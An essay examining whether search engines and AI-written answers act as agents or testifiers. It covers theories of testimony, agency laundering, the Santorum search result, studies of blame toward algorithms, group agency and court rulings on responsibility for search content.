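In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) complain that philosophers usually set a single threshold for agency, such as having intentions, and then find that machines don't meet it. They think agency comes in kinds as well as degrees. A self-driving car, for example, may have a lot of agency on the road but little or none in dealing with people. It may control its speed and position better than a human driver but do badly when an ambulance has to get down a narrow street. Pedestrians in Lisbon might expect the car to drive partly onto the pavement, which might alarm pedestrians in San Francisco.

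A social agent, in their sense, responds to social norms and institutions and intervenes in people's dealings without a person directing each step. They apply Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for minimal agency to chatbots, and they read that account as open to machines:

- The agent is distinct from its surroundings. A conversation has at least two parties, so a chatbot that takes part in one counts as an individual, at least minimally.
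- The agent is a source of activity. A gliding bird adjusts its flight, whereas a cloud doesn't. A chatbot adjusts its replies to its own built-in constraints, such as the 23 rules for ethical conversation in a chatbot called Sparrow.
- The agent regulates what it does by norms. A chatbot keeps to what people expect of someone they are talking to.

The first condition seems to assume that a real conversation is taking place, which a critic would deny. Symons and Abumusab answer that the critic begs the question by ruling out conversations with anything that isn't already an agent. They prefer the common-sense view that a conversation of some sort often does take place. But elsewhere in the paper they argue that common sense is too vague and too easily fooled to judge what is an agent. It is hard to see why common sense should be more reliable about conversations.

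A search engine that returns links meets the last two conditions about as well as a chatbot does. For example, it limits how many results come from one site and withholds some demeaning autocomplete suggestions. It does worse on the first condition, because few people would call a query and a list of links a conversation. AI Mode, with its follow-up questions, does better. On this account, the same service could be a social agent in one feature and not in another.

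### Communication that depends on the receiver

The sociologist Elena Esposito reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the receiver. *Artificial Communication?* (Esposito 2017) opens with the sentence "Algorithms are social agents" and argues that the important question is whether they can communicate, not whether they can think. Esposito follows Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication happens when somebody understands that somebody else meant to convey something, whatever the sender actually thought. If a man waves away a fly and his neighbour takes this for a greeting, communication has taken place. Someone who looks at her watch learns the time, but this isn't communication, because she doesn't suppose that the watch meant to tell her.

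Luhmann's theory also requires "double contingency". When two people meet in a narrow corridor, each could step either way, each chooses according to what the other seems about to do, and both know this. An algorithm that only follows instructions has no such freedom. Esposito replies that it can borrow some from people. A child who plays with a robotic toy mostly gets back her own choices in a new form. A system that learns from the web reworks other people's choices, so it gives its user something that came from neither the user nor the system. Esposito's main example is Google's use of the links people make between pages. The woman looking for the Norton pub likewise gets results that depend partly on strangers' clicks.

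This explains how a list that nobody composed can surprise her and still fit her query. But the strangers weren't addressing her, so she has to supply the idea that someone means to tell her something. She is communicating if she takes the list as advice, but not if she reads it as she would read a watch, so communication is a property of the encounter and not of the software. Esposito leaves open whether to extend the concept of communication to algorithms or to find a new one.

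Full double contingency is easier to find between site owners and the company, but that exchange is between people. An owner rewrites her page titles because she expects them to rank higher, engineers change the ranking because they expect owners to do this, and both sides know it.

Esposito (2022) adds in *Artificial Communication* that the web uses lists to produce more lists, so a searcher also contributes to what strangers see without meaning to tell them anything.

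### Asking whom to ask

Testimony is narrower than communication in Luhmann's sense, which includes greetings and jokes. Testimony means telling someone that something is so, in a way that gives them a reason to believe it. In 2018, the philosophers Hanna Gunn and Michael Lynch compared searching with testimony, writing that consulting Google "is like asking someone about whom to ask for an answer" (quoted in Narayanan and De Cremer, 2022, *"Google Told Me So!" On the Bent Testimony of Search Engine Algorithms*). The testimony comes from whoever wrote the page. When a woman searches for "flu symptoms" and reads a health agency's page, the agency tells her the symptoms, and Google has only directed her there.

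Narayanan and De Cremer think this view may overlook what the ranking does. They imagine a website called Xoogle that sends each visitor to a random page. Xoogle's users would depend on the people who wrote the pages just as Google's do, but they would be finding things out in a very different way. The objection is a little unfair, because someone who names a stranger at random hasn't seriously answered the question of whom to ask. But it shows that an account of search has to explain what makes a good answer to that question.

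Thomas Simpson offered such an account in 2012. According to the summary in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool*, he describes search engines as surrogate experts, because they do what a knowledgeable person does when she tells someone where to look. He would assess them in four ways:

- **Precision and recall.** Precision is the share of the results that are relevant, and recall is the share of the web's relevant pages that the engine returns. If the web has 40 relevant pages and an engine returns ten links, eight of them relevant, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.2.
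- **Timeliness.** A relevant page should come early in the list.
- **Authority.** A credible page should come early too.
- **Objectivity.** The order should be a defensible judgement about which pages are more relevant than others.

Simpson illustrates objectivity with a search for "important philosophers" that lists all the Germans first and all the French last. Every philosopher on the list is relevant, none is missing, and the first link may be excellent. The list's only fault is that nothing justifies ranking every German above every French philosopher. This counts against the suggestion, in the post from the Institute of Network Cultures, that the other three measures already cover objectivity.

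His main worry was personalisation. An engine that learns what someone likes may keep showing her pages that agree with her, and only "epistemic saints", who look for opposing views every time, would escape the effect. He advised serious enquirers to turn personalisation off. The post replies that good informants personalise too, since someone who asks a friend about restaurants wants to hear about nearby ones. It also describes a worse case, in which two neighbours with the same habits search for a civil rights leader, and one gets racist pages because she shares a house with a racist. According to the post, a search engine should make clear what it has assumed about the person asking, as people expect an informant to do.

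Simpson agrees with Gunn and Lynch on the central point, that search engines testify about who might be a good source and not about what the source says. If the health agency gets a symptom wrong, the engine may still have been right to recommend the agency.

### Bent testimony

Narayanan and De Cremer argue that in practice people don't distinguish the recommendation from the claim. In their main example, Betty asks her friend Ashish whether climate change is real. Ashish, a keen activist, has collected articles on the subject for years. He hands her the pile with the ones he thinks most relevant and useful to her on top. Betty trusts his ordering, reads only the first few, and forms new beliefs about the climate. Ashish has clearly influenced those beliefs, though he said nothing about climate change himself. If Betty had typed her question into Google, an algorithm would have ordered the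 results.

Their argument from this case goes roughly as follows:

1. Most searchers open only the first few links.
2. They do so because they trust the search engine to put good pages first.
3. The first few pages usually agree with one another, so a searcher meets only one or two claims.
4. In effect, she treats the ranking as a recommendation of those pages.
5. People have no settled convention about whether recommending a page also means vouching for what it says.
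6. She acts as if it does, and believes the claim partly for that reason.

In 2017, the philosopher Regina Rini used the term "bent testimony" for a similar situation on social media. Someone who shares a news story may not mean to endorse it, but their friends mostly assume that the sharer believes it. The same doubt arises if Ashish sends Betty a video lecture and says she will find it interesting. He may think the lecturer is right, or wrong in an instructive way. Narayanan and De Cremer find the same ambiguity in Google's descriptions of its own service, which sometimes stress usefulness and relevance and sometimes suggest that highly ranked pages should be accurate.

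Studies of how people use results pages support the first step well. Joachims and colleagues found in 2007 that people looked longest at the first link and were most likely to click on it, with sharp drops from the second link onwards. In the same year, Pan and colleagues found that people strongly preferred higher links even when those links were obviously less relevant. The second step is less secure, because people who choose the higher links aren't necessarily trusting the search engine's judgement. Oulasvirta and colleagues found in 2009 that a long list overwhelms people, who then use its order as a shortcut.

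Studies of clicks also can't establish the last step, which is about what people believe after reading. A researcher could test it by giving everyone the same article on an unfamiliar subject and telling half that it was the first search result and the other half that it was the ninth. If the first group were more confident in the article's main claim, the ranking would work as a kind of endorsement. If both groups were equally confident, the ranking would affect only which articles people read.

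Even if every step holds, the argument is about how users treat the algorithm. Narayanan and De Cremer explicitly do not claim that it testifies, but they conclude that people ought to treat search engines as testifiers because so many rely on them as if they were. That conclusion needs a further premise, because mistaking a thunderstorm for a warning doesn't make anybody answerable for sending one. The missing premise may be that a search company knows how people read its rankings and encourages that reading, which would be a reason to hold the company to it.

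### Beliefs, intentions and beetles

A sceptic may say that an algorithm's testimony can't be bent, because algorithms can't testify at all. On this view, a person who shares a story on social media could have stated it in her own words, whereas an algorithm has no beliefs to express and no intention to tell anyone anything. Narayanan and De Cremer reply that testimony requires neither belief nor intention, and they give two cases inspired by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In one, a creationist teacher explains the theory of evolution without believing it, and her pupils learn it from her. In the other, Ashish says something to his friends, and Betty overhears and believes him, though he didn't intend her to.

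The cases show only that a speaker needn't believe the particular claim or intend the particular listener to hear it. This is compatible with a rule that only beings with beliefs and intentions can testify. The teacher has many beliefs, including some about what the theory says, and she means to teach it. Ashish intends to tell somebody. Lackey seems to think that only humans can testify.

Another objection is that searchers don't depend much on the ranking. If a friend hands someone a sealed box and says there is a beetle in it, she can only take his word for it. If the box is transparent, she can see the beetle for herself. A results page is partly transparent, since it shows where each page comes from and usually some of its text. Someone looking for Wikipedia's article on the Paris Agreement will find it whether it comes first or fourth, and will ignore travel guides to Paris. Narayanan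 and De Cremer reply that the box is more often translucent. She can make out something small and dark, so she would reject the word "butterfly" but accept "beetle". Similarly, the ranking matters most when the searcher doesn't know which sources on a subject are good, or when several plausible pages disagree.

### A library shelf instead of a speaker

Joshua Habgood-Coote, who repeated some of Noble's searches in 2022, thinks the comparison with testimony is strained. People mostly type keywords instead of asking questions, speakers don't normally reply with ranked lists, and Google's own staff don't seem to think of search as testimony. But a single word can be a question if the listener knows what the speaker wants, and staff can be wrong about how the public uses their product. The point about ranked lists is stronger, although Ashish did reply with one.

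Habgood-Coote compares a search engine to a library's classification system. Suppose a library has a shelf labelled "Britain", and every book on it is about England. Each book may be relevant, accurate and well written, but the shelf as a whole gives a distorted picture of Britain because it leaves out Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the places that Britain colonised. Someone could redescribe this distortion as a false statement, that Britain is just England. Habgood-Coote accepts that the shelf would convey false information, but he thinks its main fault is in how it handles the subject.

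He also mentions differences between search and a library. The web keeps changing, and so do the results. Searchers can type whatever they like, so the engine has to infer the subject. "Courgettes grow UK" could be about how to grow courgettes in Britain, where they grow best there, or the history of growing them there. The engine also has to rank its results by a combination of relevance, accuracy, quality and amount of information.

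The comparison with a library is weakest on ranking. A librarian who shelves a flat-earth book under "Earth, shape of" isn't recommending it, and no reader thinks she is. If she put it on a stand by the entrance, readers might reasonably think she was. A search engine can't classify pages without also putting one of them first.

### Which question the engine answers

The philosopher Jessie Munton prefers to evaluate search engines without deciding whether they are speakers or experts. In 2022 she divided their task into identifying the searcher's question and then directing the searcher to pages that help answer it. Someone who searches for "how to cook eggs" is asking a question about a question: where to find information about how to cook eggs, so a list of pages is a sensible reply.

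A question divides the ways the world could be according to its possible answers, and a page is relevant if it rules some of those answers out. Suppose someone wants to know when the kitchen at the Norton, a pub, closes, and the possible answers are eight, nine, ten and eleven. The pub's own page leaves one answer. A review by someone who arrived at half past nine and found the kitchen closed leaves two. A history of the building leaves all four. The pub's page is therefore the most relevant and the history the least, even if this searcher would enjoy the history most. An out-of-date page could leave only the wrong answer, so accuracy has to count as well. Munton says that the order of results should ideally reflect how likely the searcher is to find accurate, relevant information.

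It follows that pleasing users is neither necessary nor sufficient for a search engine to do its job well. Munton imagines a person who types "vehicle registration" hoping to find philosophy about vehicles of mental representation. Pages about cars would disappoint this person, but nobody would blame the engine for returning them.

The first part of the task is harder to judge. If the results determined what the question was, every list would answer its own question perfectly. Munton therefore looks at what an engine's interpretations make easy or difficult to find. Someone who searches "Are the tiger cubs safe?" may want to know whether the cubs are in danger or whether they are dangerous. An engine that always chose the first meaning would make it harder to find out whether the cubs are dangerous. If it did this for enough people, it could also affect what they thought was worth asking.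 But making some information easier to find makes other information harder to find, and Munton accepts that standards of knowledge alone can't decide which information people should care about.

These models detect different faults:

| Model | False statement: a page gives the wrong closing time | Distorted topic: every result for "Britain" is about England | Misdirected inquiry: a worried parent gets pages about the cubs' welfare |
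|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whom to ask | Mainly the author's fault, unless the source was a poor choice | A fault under Simpson's test of objectivity | Hard to describe |
| Bent testimony | A fault in what "Google told" the reader | Hard to detect if each page is accurate | Hard to describe |
| Classification | A fault in one of several measures | The main fault | A fault, because the engine has misread the subject |
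| Answering a question | A fault | A fault if the question was broad | The main fault |

The same page of results can also be acceptable under one model and wrong under another. Suppose a tenth of what people publish about a vaccine repeats a false rumour. A fair picture of that material would include the rumour, as a good library keeps books that are wrong. But if readers take the top results as claims that the engine vouches for, putting the rumour there is close to telling them something false. Which judgement matters more depends partly on what people use the list for, and a historian of the rumour may type the same words as a parent at a clinic.

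### An answer without an author

All these models were designed mainly for lists of links, where each claim has an author and the engine at most recommends that author. An AI-written answer can contain a sentence that appears on none of the pages it links to. Google had already moved partly in this direction with the boxes that answer simple questions at the top of the page, which Narayanan and De Cremer call arguably as close as Google gets to a direct assertion. But when a box copies a passage from a website, the passage still has an author.

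Suppose one web page advises adults with flu to return to work a day after their fever ends, and another advises keeping children at home longer. A language model combines them into "People with flu can return to work or school a day after their fever ends", and the search engine adds links to both pages. A parent who sends her daughter back to school on this advice hasn't relied on either author's word, since neither said this about schoolchildren. In Gunn and Lynch's terms, she asked the search engine whom to ask, but it gave her an answer.

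The bent-testimony argument changes too. With a list, the parent had to guess whether recommending a page meant vouching for its claims. The new sentence states the claim directly, which removes that doubt, but she may now doubt whether anyone stands behind the statement.

If asserting something requires believing it and intending to say it, then a language model without beliefs or intentions asserts nothing. The parent has at best a piece of evidence, like a thermometer reading. Narayanan and De Cremer report that Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler each suggest a different test, on which a machine can assert only if it is capable of insincerity, that is, of breaking the rule that assertions should represent the truth. A thermometer can be wrong but not insincere. If a company instructed a language model to call an advertiser's pub the best in Rochester whatever the reviews say, the answer would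 certainly break the rule. But the insincerity would seem to be the company's, just as a lie in a letter is the writer's. A model would be a stronger candidate for insincerity if, without anyone having told it to, it gave one answer while its internal states represented another as true.

In Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller's account, a machine gives "quasi-testimony" if its makers designed its output to seem like testimony to the people who receive it, and if the output conforms to the standards that would apply to a person in a similar situation. This requires neither insincerity nor a mind. A recorded loudspeaker announcement can qualify, because passengers rightly expect it to be as reliable as one made by a member of staff. AI-written answers easily meet the first condition, but the second is harder for them to meet. Staff can check a recorded announcement before anyone hears it, but perhaps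 nobody checked the sentence about school before the parent read it.

A notice that answers may contain mistakes doesn't remove the difficulty. When a person says "the kitchen closes at eight, but check," the warning weakens the claim, and the listener will probably check. A notice under every answer doesn't show which answers need checking, so readers may stop noticing it and keep relying on the answers as plain statements.

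Hu and colleagues found inconsistencies between Google's AI-written answers on baby care and the snippets beside them. Such inconsistency is a useful test of how well the testimony model fits. A friend who contradicted himself would have to take back one of his statements, but a library can hold two books with conflicting advice without having to retract anything. The inconsistency is a failure of testimony if parents expect Google to behave like the friend, but if they use the page like a library shelf, they may even learn from it that the advice is disputed.

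The faults in the table can also occur within a single paragraph. An answer about Britain may cover only England, and one about the tiger cubs may cover only their health. A list of ten links can cover both meanings of an ambiguous question, but a short answer often has room for only one. The searcher can correct this with a follow-up question, but only if she notices that the engine has answered a different question.

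The studies of clicks that Narayanan and De Cremer rely on provide little evidence of how far people trust AI-written answers. They used lists of links, where choosing the first link can be a sign of trust, but people can't make that choice when the page offers a single answer. A more direct experiment would show people the same sentence about flu as an AI-written answer, as a quotation from a named health agency, or as an unsigned note. It would measure how confident they were in the sentence and whether they opened the linked pages. If half the sentences were false, the experiment could also test whether people trusted the true ones more. If they did, high average trust would be much less worrying.

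## Who answers for the results, and whom the single agent hides

A parent who sends her daughter back to school too early because of an AI-written answer may complain that Google told her to. She has named the company, but not the people whose decisions put the answer on her screen or the people who could stop the next parent from reading it. A complaint about a list of links has the same problem, because thousands of people make choices that affect a ranking, and most of them don't work for Google.

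### The people behind a results page

Five groups matter most:

- **Engineers** decide which signals the ranking function uses, how much each one counts and which changes to release.
- **Quality raters** score sample results against guidelines that Google writes. Google has put their number at about 16,000 and hires them through outside contractors. It uses their scores to train and test its rankers, not to move the particular pages they look at.
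- **Advertisers** bid for the space around the unpaid links, and their money pays for the service. In 1998 Brin and Page themselves warned that advertising would bias a search engine against the interests of the people who search.
- **Site owners** write pages that they hope will rank well, and many pay consultants in search engine optimisation to help.
- **Users** supply the queries, clicks and links that the system learns from, usually without thinking of this as a contribution.

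A site owner wants her page to rank first whether or not it is the best, and the search engine's engineers try to stop her if it isn't. Someone who says that the algorithm prefers her page describes the outcome of this contest as if it were one party's opinion.

In *Algorithmically recognizable*, Gillespie says that site owners are the group scholars most often overlook. Site owners study the search engine and shape their pages to suit it, though he says people picture them waiting passively to be chosen. His main example is a political joke that topped Google's results for years.

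### How Rick Santorum's name got a second meaning

In 2003 Rick Santorum, a Republican senator, defended laws against private sexual acts and likened homosexuality to adultery, polygamy and incest. Dan Savage, who writes a newspaper column about sex, asked his readers to invent a sexual meaning for the word "santorum". They sent more than 3,000 suggestions and voted on the best. Savage posted the winner, a crude definition about anal sex, on spreadingsantorum.com. Readers, bloggers and journalists linked to the site, and it soon became Google's first result for the senator's name, above his official pages and his Wikipedia entry.

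The ranking system treated links as signs of a page's value, and Savage's readers supplied the links. Gillespie doubts that anyone can cleanly separate such a campaign from honest linking. Companies urge customers to post about their products, activists gather supporters online, and writers send their articles to friends, all because they want search engines to notice them.

Santorum's run for the Republican presidential nomination, announced in 2011, revived the joke. Reporters wrote about the search result, late-night comedians mentioned it, and people looked up the name and clicked on Savage's link. Their clicks gave Google more evidence that the page was what people wanted. That September, Santorum asked Google to remove the site and said he suspected it would have done so for Joe Biden. Google refused, saying its results reflected what was on the web. Its head of global communications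 pointed out that some people were finding Savage's page the best answer to their question.

In late February 2012, just after Google announced 40 changes to its search algorithm, the site's main page dropped off Google's first page of results. A company representative told the search journalist Danny Sullivan that changes to SafeSearch, the filter for adult content, had caused the drop. But the new first result was an Urban Dictionary entry that repeated Savage's definition word for word. Another expert credited a new method of recognising official pages. Gillespie adds a third possibility, an update against low-quality sites, and thinks that Google's engineers may not have known the cause.

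He doubts that anyone at Google demoted the page on purpose, but he thinks the case is more significant if nobody did. The engineers still had to decide how to tell adult pages from others, official pages from unofficial ones, and activism from spam. A rule that favours official pages gives a senator's own site an advantage over his critics' sites. Engineers could have written the opposite rule, reasoning that official voices already have other ways to be heard. Whoever chose the rule made a political judgement that affected Savage, probably without thinking of him.

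### What Sundar Pichai told Congress

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified before Congress on 11 December 2018. The House Judiciary Committee (2018) had announced that the hearing would examine potential bias in the company's filtering practices. Representative Lamar Smith alleged that Google's employees had deliberately built their own biases into its search algorithms and that management allowed it. According to Packt Hub, Pichai replied that Google doesn't manually intervene on any particular search result. When Representative Zoe Lofgren asked why an image search for "idiot" returned pictures of Donald Trump, Pichai described an automatic process that matches keywords to pages and ranks the pages by more than 200 signals.

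Abril (2018), in *Lawmakers Grill Google CEO Sundar Pichai. But He Emerges Merely Singed*, reports a stronger claim, that Google employees cannot influence search results. Google's engineers influence results whenever they release a change, just as a finance minister who never touches an individual's tax bill still influences everyone's bill by setting the rates. The stronger claim is therefore false if Pichai meant it literally.

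The weaker claim describes most ranking fairly well, and it counters the suspicion that an employee with a grudge was pushing conservative sites down one by one. But it has exceptions. Gillespie notes that Google temporarily demoted the retailers J.C. Penney and Overstock because it disapproved of how they had optimised their sites. In 2009, after first refusing, Google also removed a racist picture of Michelle Obama from its image results. Pichai could reply that these were penalties and removals, not ordinary ranking decisions, but Google wrote the guidelines that allow such exceptions, so leaving Savage's page in first place was also a decision.

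### Agency laundering

Pointing to an automatic process can be an honest explanation or an evasion. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, propose a way to tell which. They imagine a university department chair who wants to abolish phlogiston studies. She has the authority to do it herself but fears the anger of the phlogistologists, so she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows are on her side. When people complain, she says that the committee decided.

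Just as a criminal launders money by mixing it with legitimate income, the chair hides her decision behind a respectable process. On Rubel and colleagues' definition, someone launders her agency if:

1. she is morally responsible for some area of activity;
2. she ensures that something else, such as a committee or a program, is part of the cause of what happens there;
3. she suggests that this other thing has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability;
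4. she thereby obscures how far she caused the outcome herself; and
5. as a result, she fails to account adequately for what happened.

The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Rubel and colleagues hold that when a person is responsible for something, others may ask for her reasons. Suppose a different chair also expects any committee to abolish the subject, but appoints one because she believes in departmental democracy. She only has to explain why she handed over the decision, and she can do so truthfully.

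Rubel and colleagues draw the same distinction between two practices at Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber's app reminds drivers how close they are to their earnings goal, and a spokesperson openly described this as a way to keep them driving. Rubel and colleagues find no laundering in this practice. The app also urges drivers to work when it predicts "surge" prices, which may not happen. Travis Kalanick, who then ran the company, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." This looks like laundering to them, because Uber built the system that creates the differences in pay and then uses those differences to attract drivers.

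Rubel and colleagues' clearest case is from Facebook. In 2017 journalists at ProPublica found that they could aim adverts at users in the category "Jew hater", and Facebook's software suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said that the company had "never intended or anticipated" this use. She did give an account of the company's intentions, which is arguably what responsibility requires, but Rubel and colleagues think it was inadequate because it didn't explain why Facebook had built an advertising system with so little human supervision.

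Google's reply to Santorum resembles Kalanick's remark. Calling the results a reflection of the web suggests that nobody at Google influenced their order, although its engineers had decided how much links should count. But Google also defended a general policy of not altering individual results, which can be honest delegation, like the second chair's. Google therefore explained why it refused to remove Savage's page better than it explained why the page ranked first.

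Kalanick credited the market and Google credited the web, and neither company called its software an agent. Rubel and colleagues' third condition requires only that the process seem neutral or reliable, so a company can launder its agency just as easily by presenting an algorithm as a mirror as by presenting it as a decision-maker. Banning agent language alone would therefore do little for critics who want to make the people behind an algorithm visible.

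### Agency shared by people and software

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, propose a "triadic agency" made up of users, designers and the artefact, in which the people contribute the intentions and the artefact contributes causal power. Their example is Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The company couldn't have cheated on so many tests without software that recognised them, but the software had no plan to deceive anyone. An investigator has to include the software to explain how the fraud worked, but blaming only the software would hide the people who ordered and wrote it.

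The scheme fits a search engine less well, because its users have conflicting purposes. Savage used Google's ranking to ridicule a senator, a voter might have used it to learn about the same man, and Google used it to attract them both. Volkswagen's fraud had one purpose throughout, but the people who helped put Savage's page first shared no single purpose, so it is harder to say whose intention the ranking system was carrying out.

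### Whether blaming an algorithm protects its owner

Psychologists have tested whether people react less strongly to a wrong when an algorithm commits it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports eight studies by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, mostly about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. Its first round of screening had rated women lower than men. Some participants read that an algorithm had done the screening, and others read that a human personnel specialist had. In the study of blame, participants instead compared two companies, one that had used an algorithm and one that had used a specialist.

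The table gives average answers on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants judged | People | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 770 | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company, before learning of any discrimination | 458 | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Outrage at the company, after learning of it | the same 458 | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Blame, punishment and anger towards the company | about half of 211 | 54.4 | 59.7 |
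| The company's liability for intentional discrimination | 225, all men | 49.1 | 66.6 |

The first row shows the main finding. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the human, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. Five more experiments, which also covered race and age discrimination, found gaps in the same direction.

The evidence about the company is more mixed. People disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, and news of discrimination raised their outrage by 41 points, compared with 49 points for the company with the human screener. But the final levels of outrage at the two companies did not differ significantly. In the study of blame, people blamed the company with the algorithm about five points less. They also praised it less when its screening favoured women (41.9 compared with 50.8).

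The gap in liability is the largest in the table, but it comes from a question about intentional discrimination. Someone who thinks software can't intend anything may reasonably find less intent, and might still hold the company liable under a rule that didn't require intent.

Participants also paid attention to the people behind the algorithm when the researchers mentioned them. In a study of 783 people, outrage on a seven-point scale averaged 5.83 when a company known for treating women badly had written the software, almost the same as for a human discriminator (5.85). It averaged 4.96 when an egalitarian company run by women had written the software.

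Bigman and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of describing an algorithm as an agent, in a study of 737 people. Half read that the algorithm was like a human who forms tastes and opinions, and half read that it was a tool that performs calculations. The first group thought it more prejudiced (59.8 compared with 46.4) but was no more outraged (51.8 compared with 52.1). But the questions were about outrage at the discrimination, so the study can't show whether humanlike language takes blame away from the company.

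In an experiment reported in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues described the same image-making software to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. People given the agent description held the artist who had used the software less responsible and the technologists who had developed it more responsible. If this carries over to search, calling a ranking system an agent may move blame from one group of people to another, as well as from people to software.

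Even the finding about prejudice may depend on the setting. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, in which participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects. An algorithm may therefore not always shield its owner, though none of these experiments was about search results.

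### The company as the single agent

If people want one agent to hold to account, the company is the obvious rival to the algorithm. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on a theory of organisations that he developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit. On their account, anything is an intentional agent if it meets at least three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs.
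- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as desires or goals.
- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in the light of those beliefs.

List thinks companies and states really are agents in this sense. He argues that social scientists can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents, and that people should provisionally accept whatever their best explanations require. A crowd of pedestrians doesn't qualify, because treating it as an agent explains nothing.

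What Google wants can differ from what its managers want, though sceptics may answer that the first is just shorthand for the second. In an invented example, three managers must decide whether to release a change to the ranking. They agree that they should release it only if it helps searchers, resists spam and is fair to small sites.

| | Helps searchers | Resists spam | Fair to small sites | Release it? |
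|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on each condition and releases any change that passes all three, it will release this one, although every manager thinks it shouldn't. List and Pettit proved more general results of this kind. A group that wants consistent judgements often can't adopt the majority view on every question, so it may reach a judgement that no member holds.

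Such cases can leave a "responsibility gap", in which the blame people can fairly assign to individuals seems too small for the harm. Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 and killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law didn't hold any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Holding the company responsible would have filled the gap.

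List thinks that artificial systems can create similar gaps, and that systems above a certain level of autonomy are new agents, distinct from their makers. He compares their designers to parents, who help to shape a person but usually don't answer for what she does as an adult. He says that weaker systems, however, may be best viewed as "advanced tools".

A ranking system arguably meets List's three conditions, if its estimates of relevance count as beliefs and its objective as a goal. But the comparison with parents fails, because parents can't directly adjust their adult daughter's values each day. List's argument for treating companies as agents also gives the ranking system little support. We can explain the fall of Savage's page without attributing beliefs or desires to the system, since its adult filter may simply have classified the page as adult. Explaining why Google built the filter,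 refused Santorum's request and publicly defended the refusal is much harder without mentioning what the company wanted and believed.

The ranking system therefore looks more like a part of the company than a separate agent. Employees are both parts of the company and agents, but they can resign or object to an instruction, whereas the ranking system has no standing in the company except what its managers give it.

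Treating the company as the agent still hides people. Savage's readers did more than any Google employee to put his page first, and they weren't members of the company. Raters who work for contractors are easy to forget too. List thinks a company's members share responsibility for its actions only if they carried out the action knowingly and freely, authorised it, or designed the organisation. He assigns human responsibility for AI systems in a similar way. An engineer who wrote the adult filter would have some responsibility for its design, but not necessarily for an effect on Savage that she couldn't have foreseen.

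List would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers had engineered them to be moral agents or someone had agreed to assume liability for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the first requirement is too demanding and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability fills the gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. Those grounds seem fairly strong for a search engine, because one company designs it, runs it and profits from it.

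### How courts attribute statements, knowledge and choices

Courts have to attribute a statement or a state of mind to someone who can pay damages or obey an order. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case brought by a businessman whose name Google's autocomplete had combined with "Scientology" and the German word for "fraud". The judges thought users would expect a real connection between the name and the added word, and they treated the suggestions as Google's own content because its software had produced them. They disagreed with a lower court, which had held that the suggestions showed only what other people had typed. Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance, but it could be liable if it failed to act after someone told it of an unlawful one.

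In 2022, the High Court of Australia held by five to two that Google had not published a newspaper article by linking to it. George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, had sued over the article, which appeared in Google's results for his name. The majority found that Google had helped people find the article but had not taken part in communicating its contents. Defteros had not sued over the words of the search result itself. The two rulings are therefore compatible, since a newspaper wrote the Australian article, whereas Google's software put the German phrases together.

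In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when its software made trades automatically. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led B2C2's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known that the buyers were mistaken about the price. The majority asked what the programmer of B2C2's software had known, from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had included the extreme price as a fallback for missing market data, not to exploit anyone's mistake, so B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

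The majority's method suits programs that do only what somebody has written into them. A programmer who trains a ranker on clicks knows how it learns, but she may know nothing about what it has learned about a pub in Rochester. Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice*. She imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a language model decide which ones qualify, and she wondered whether any human would then have made a choice that the First Amendment protects.

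Companies don't always want the same answer to the question of who is responsible for results. In 2003 Google persuaded a federal court in Oklahoma that its page rankings were opinions protected by the First Amendment. When Santorum complained, Google called its results a reflection of the web. These positions are compatible, since an opinion can be about material that other people wrote, but in the first Google claims the order of results as its own, and in the second it draws attention away from that order. Air Canada went much further in 2024, after its chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay, because the chatbot was just a part of its website.

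In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else wrote. That protects lists of links well, but it is a poor fit for answers written by the company's own language model. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law wouldn't protect AI-generated content. In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says the statement was false and didn't appear on the linked pages.

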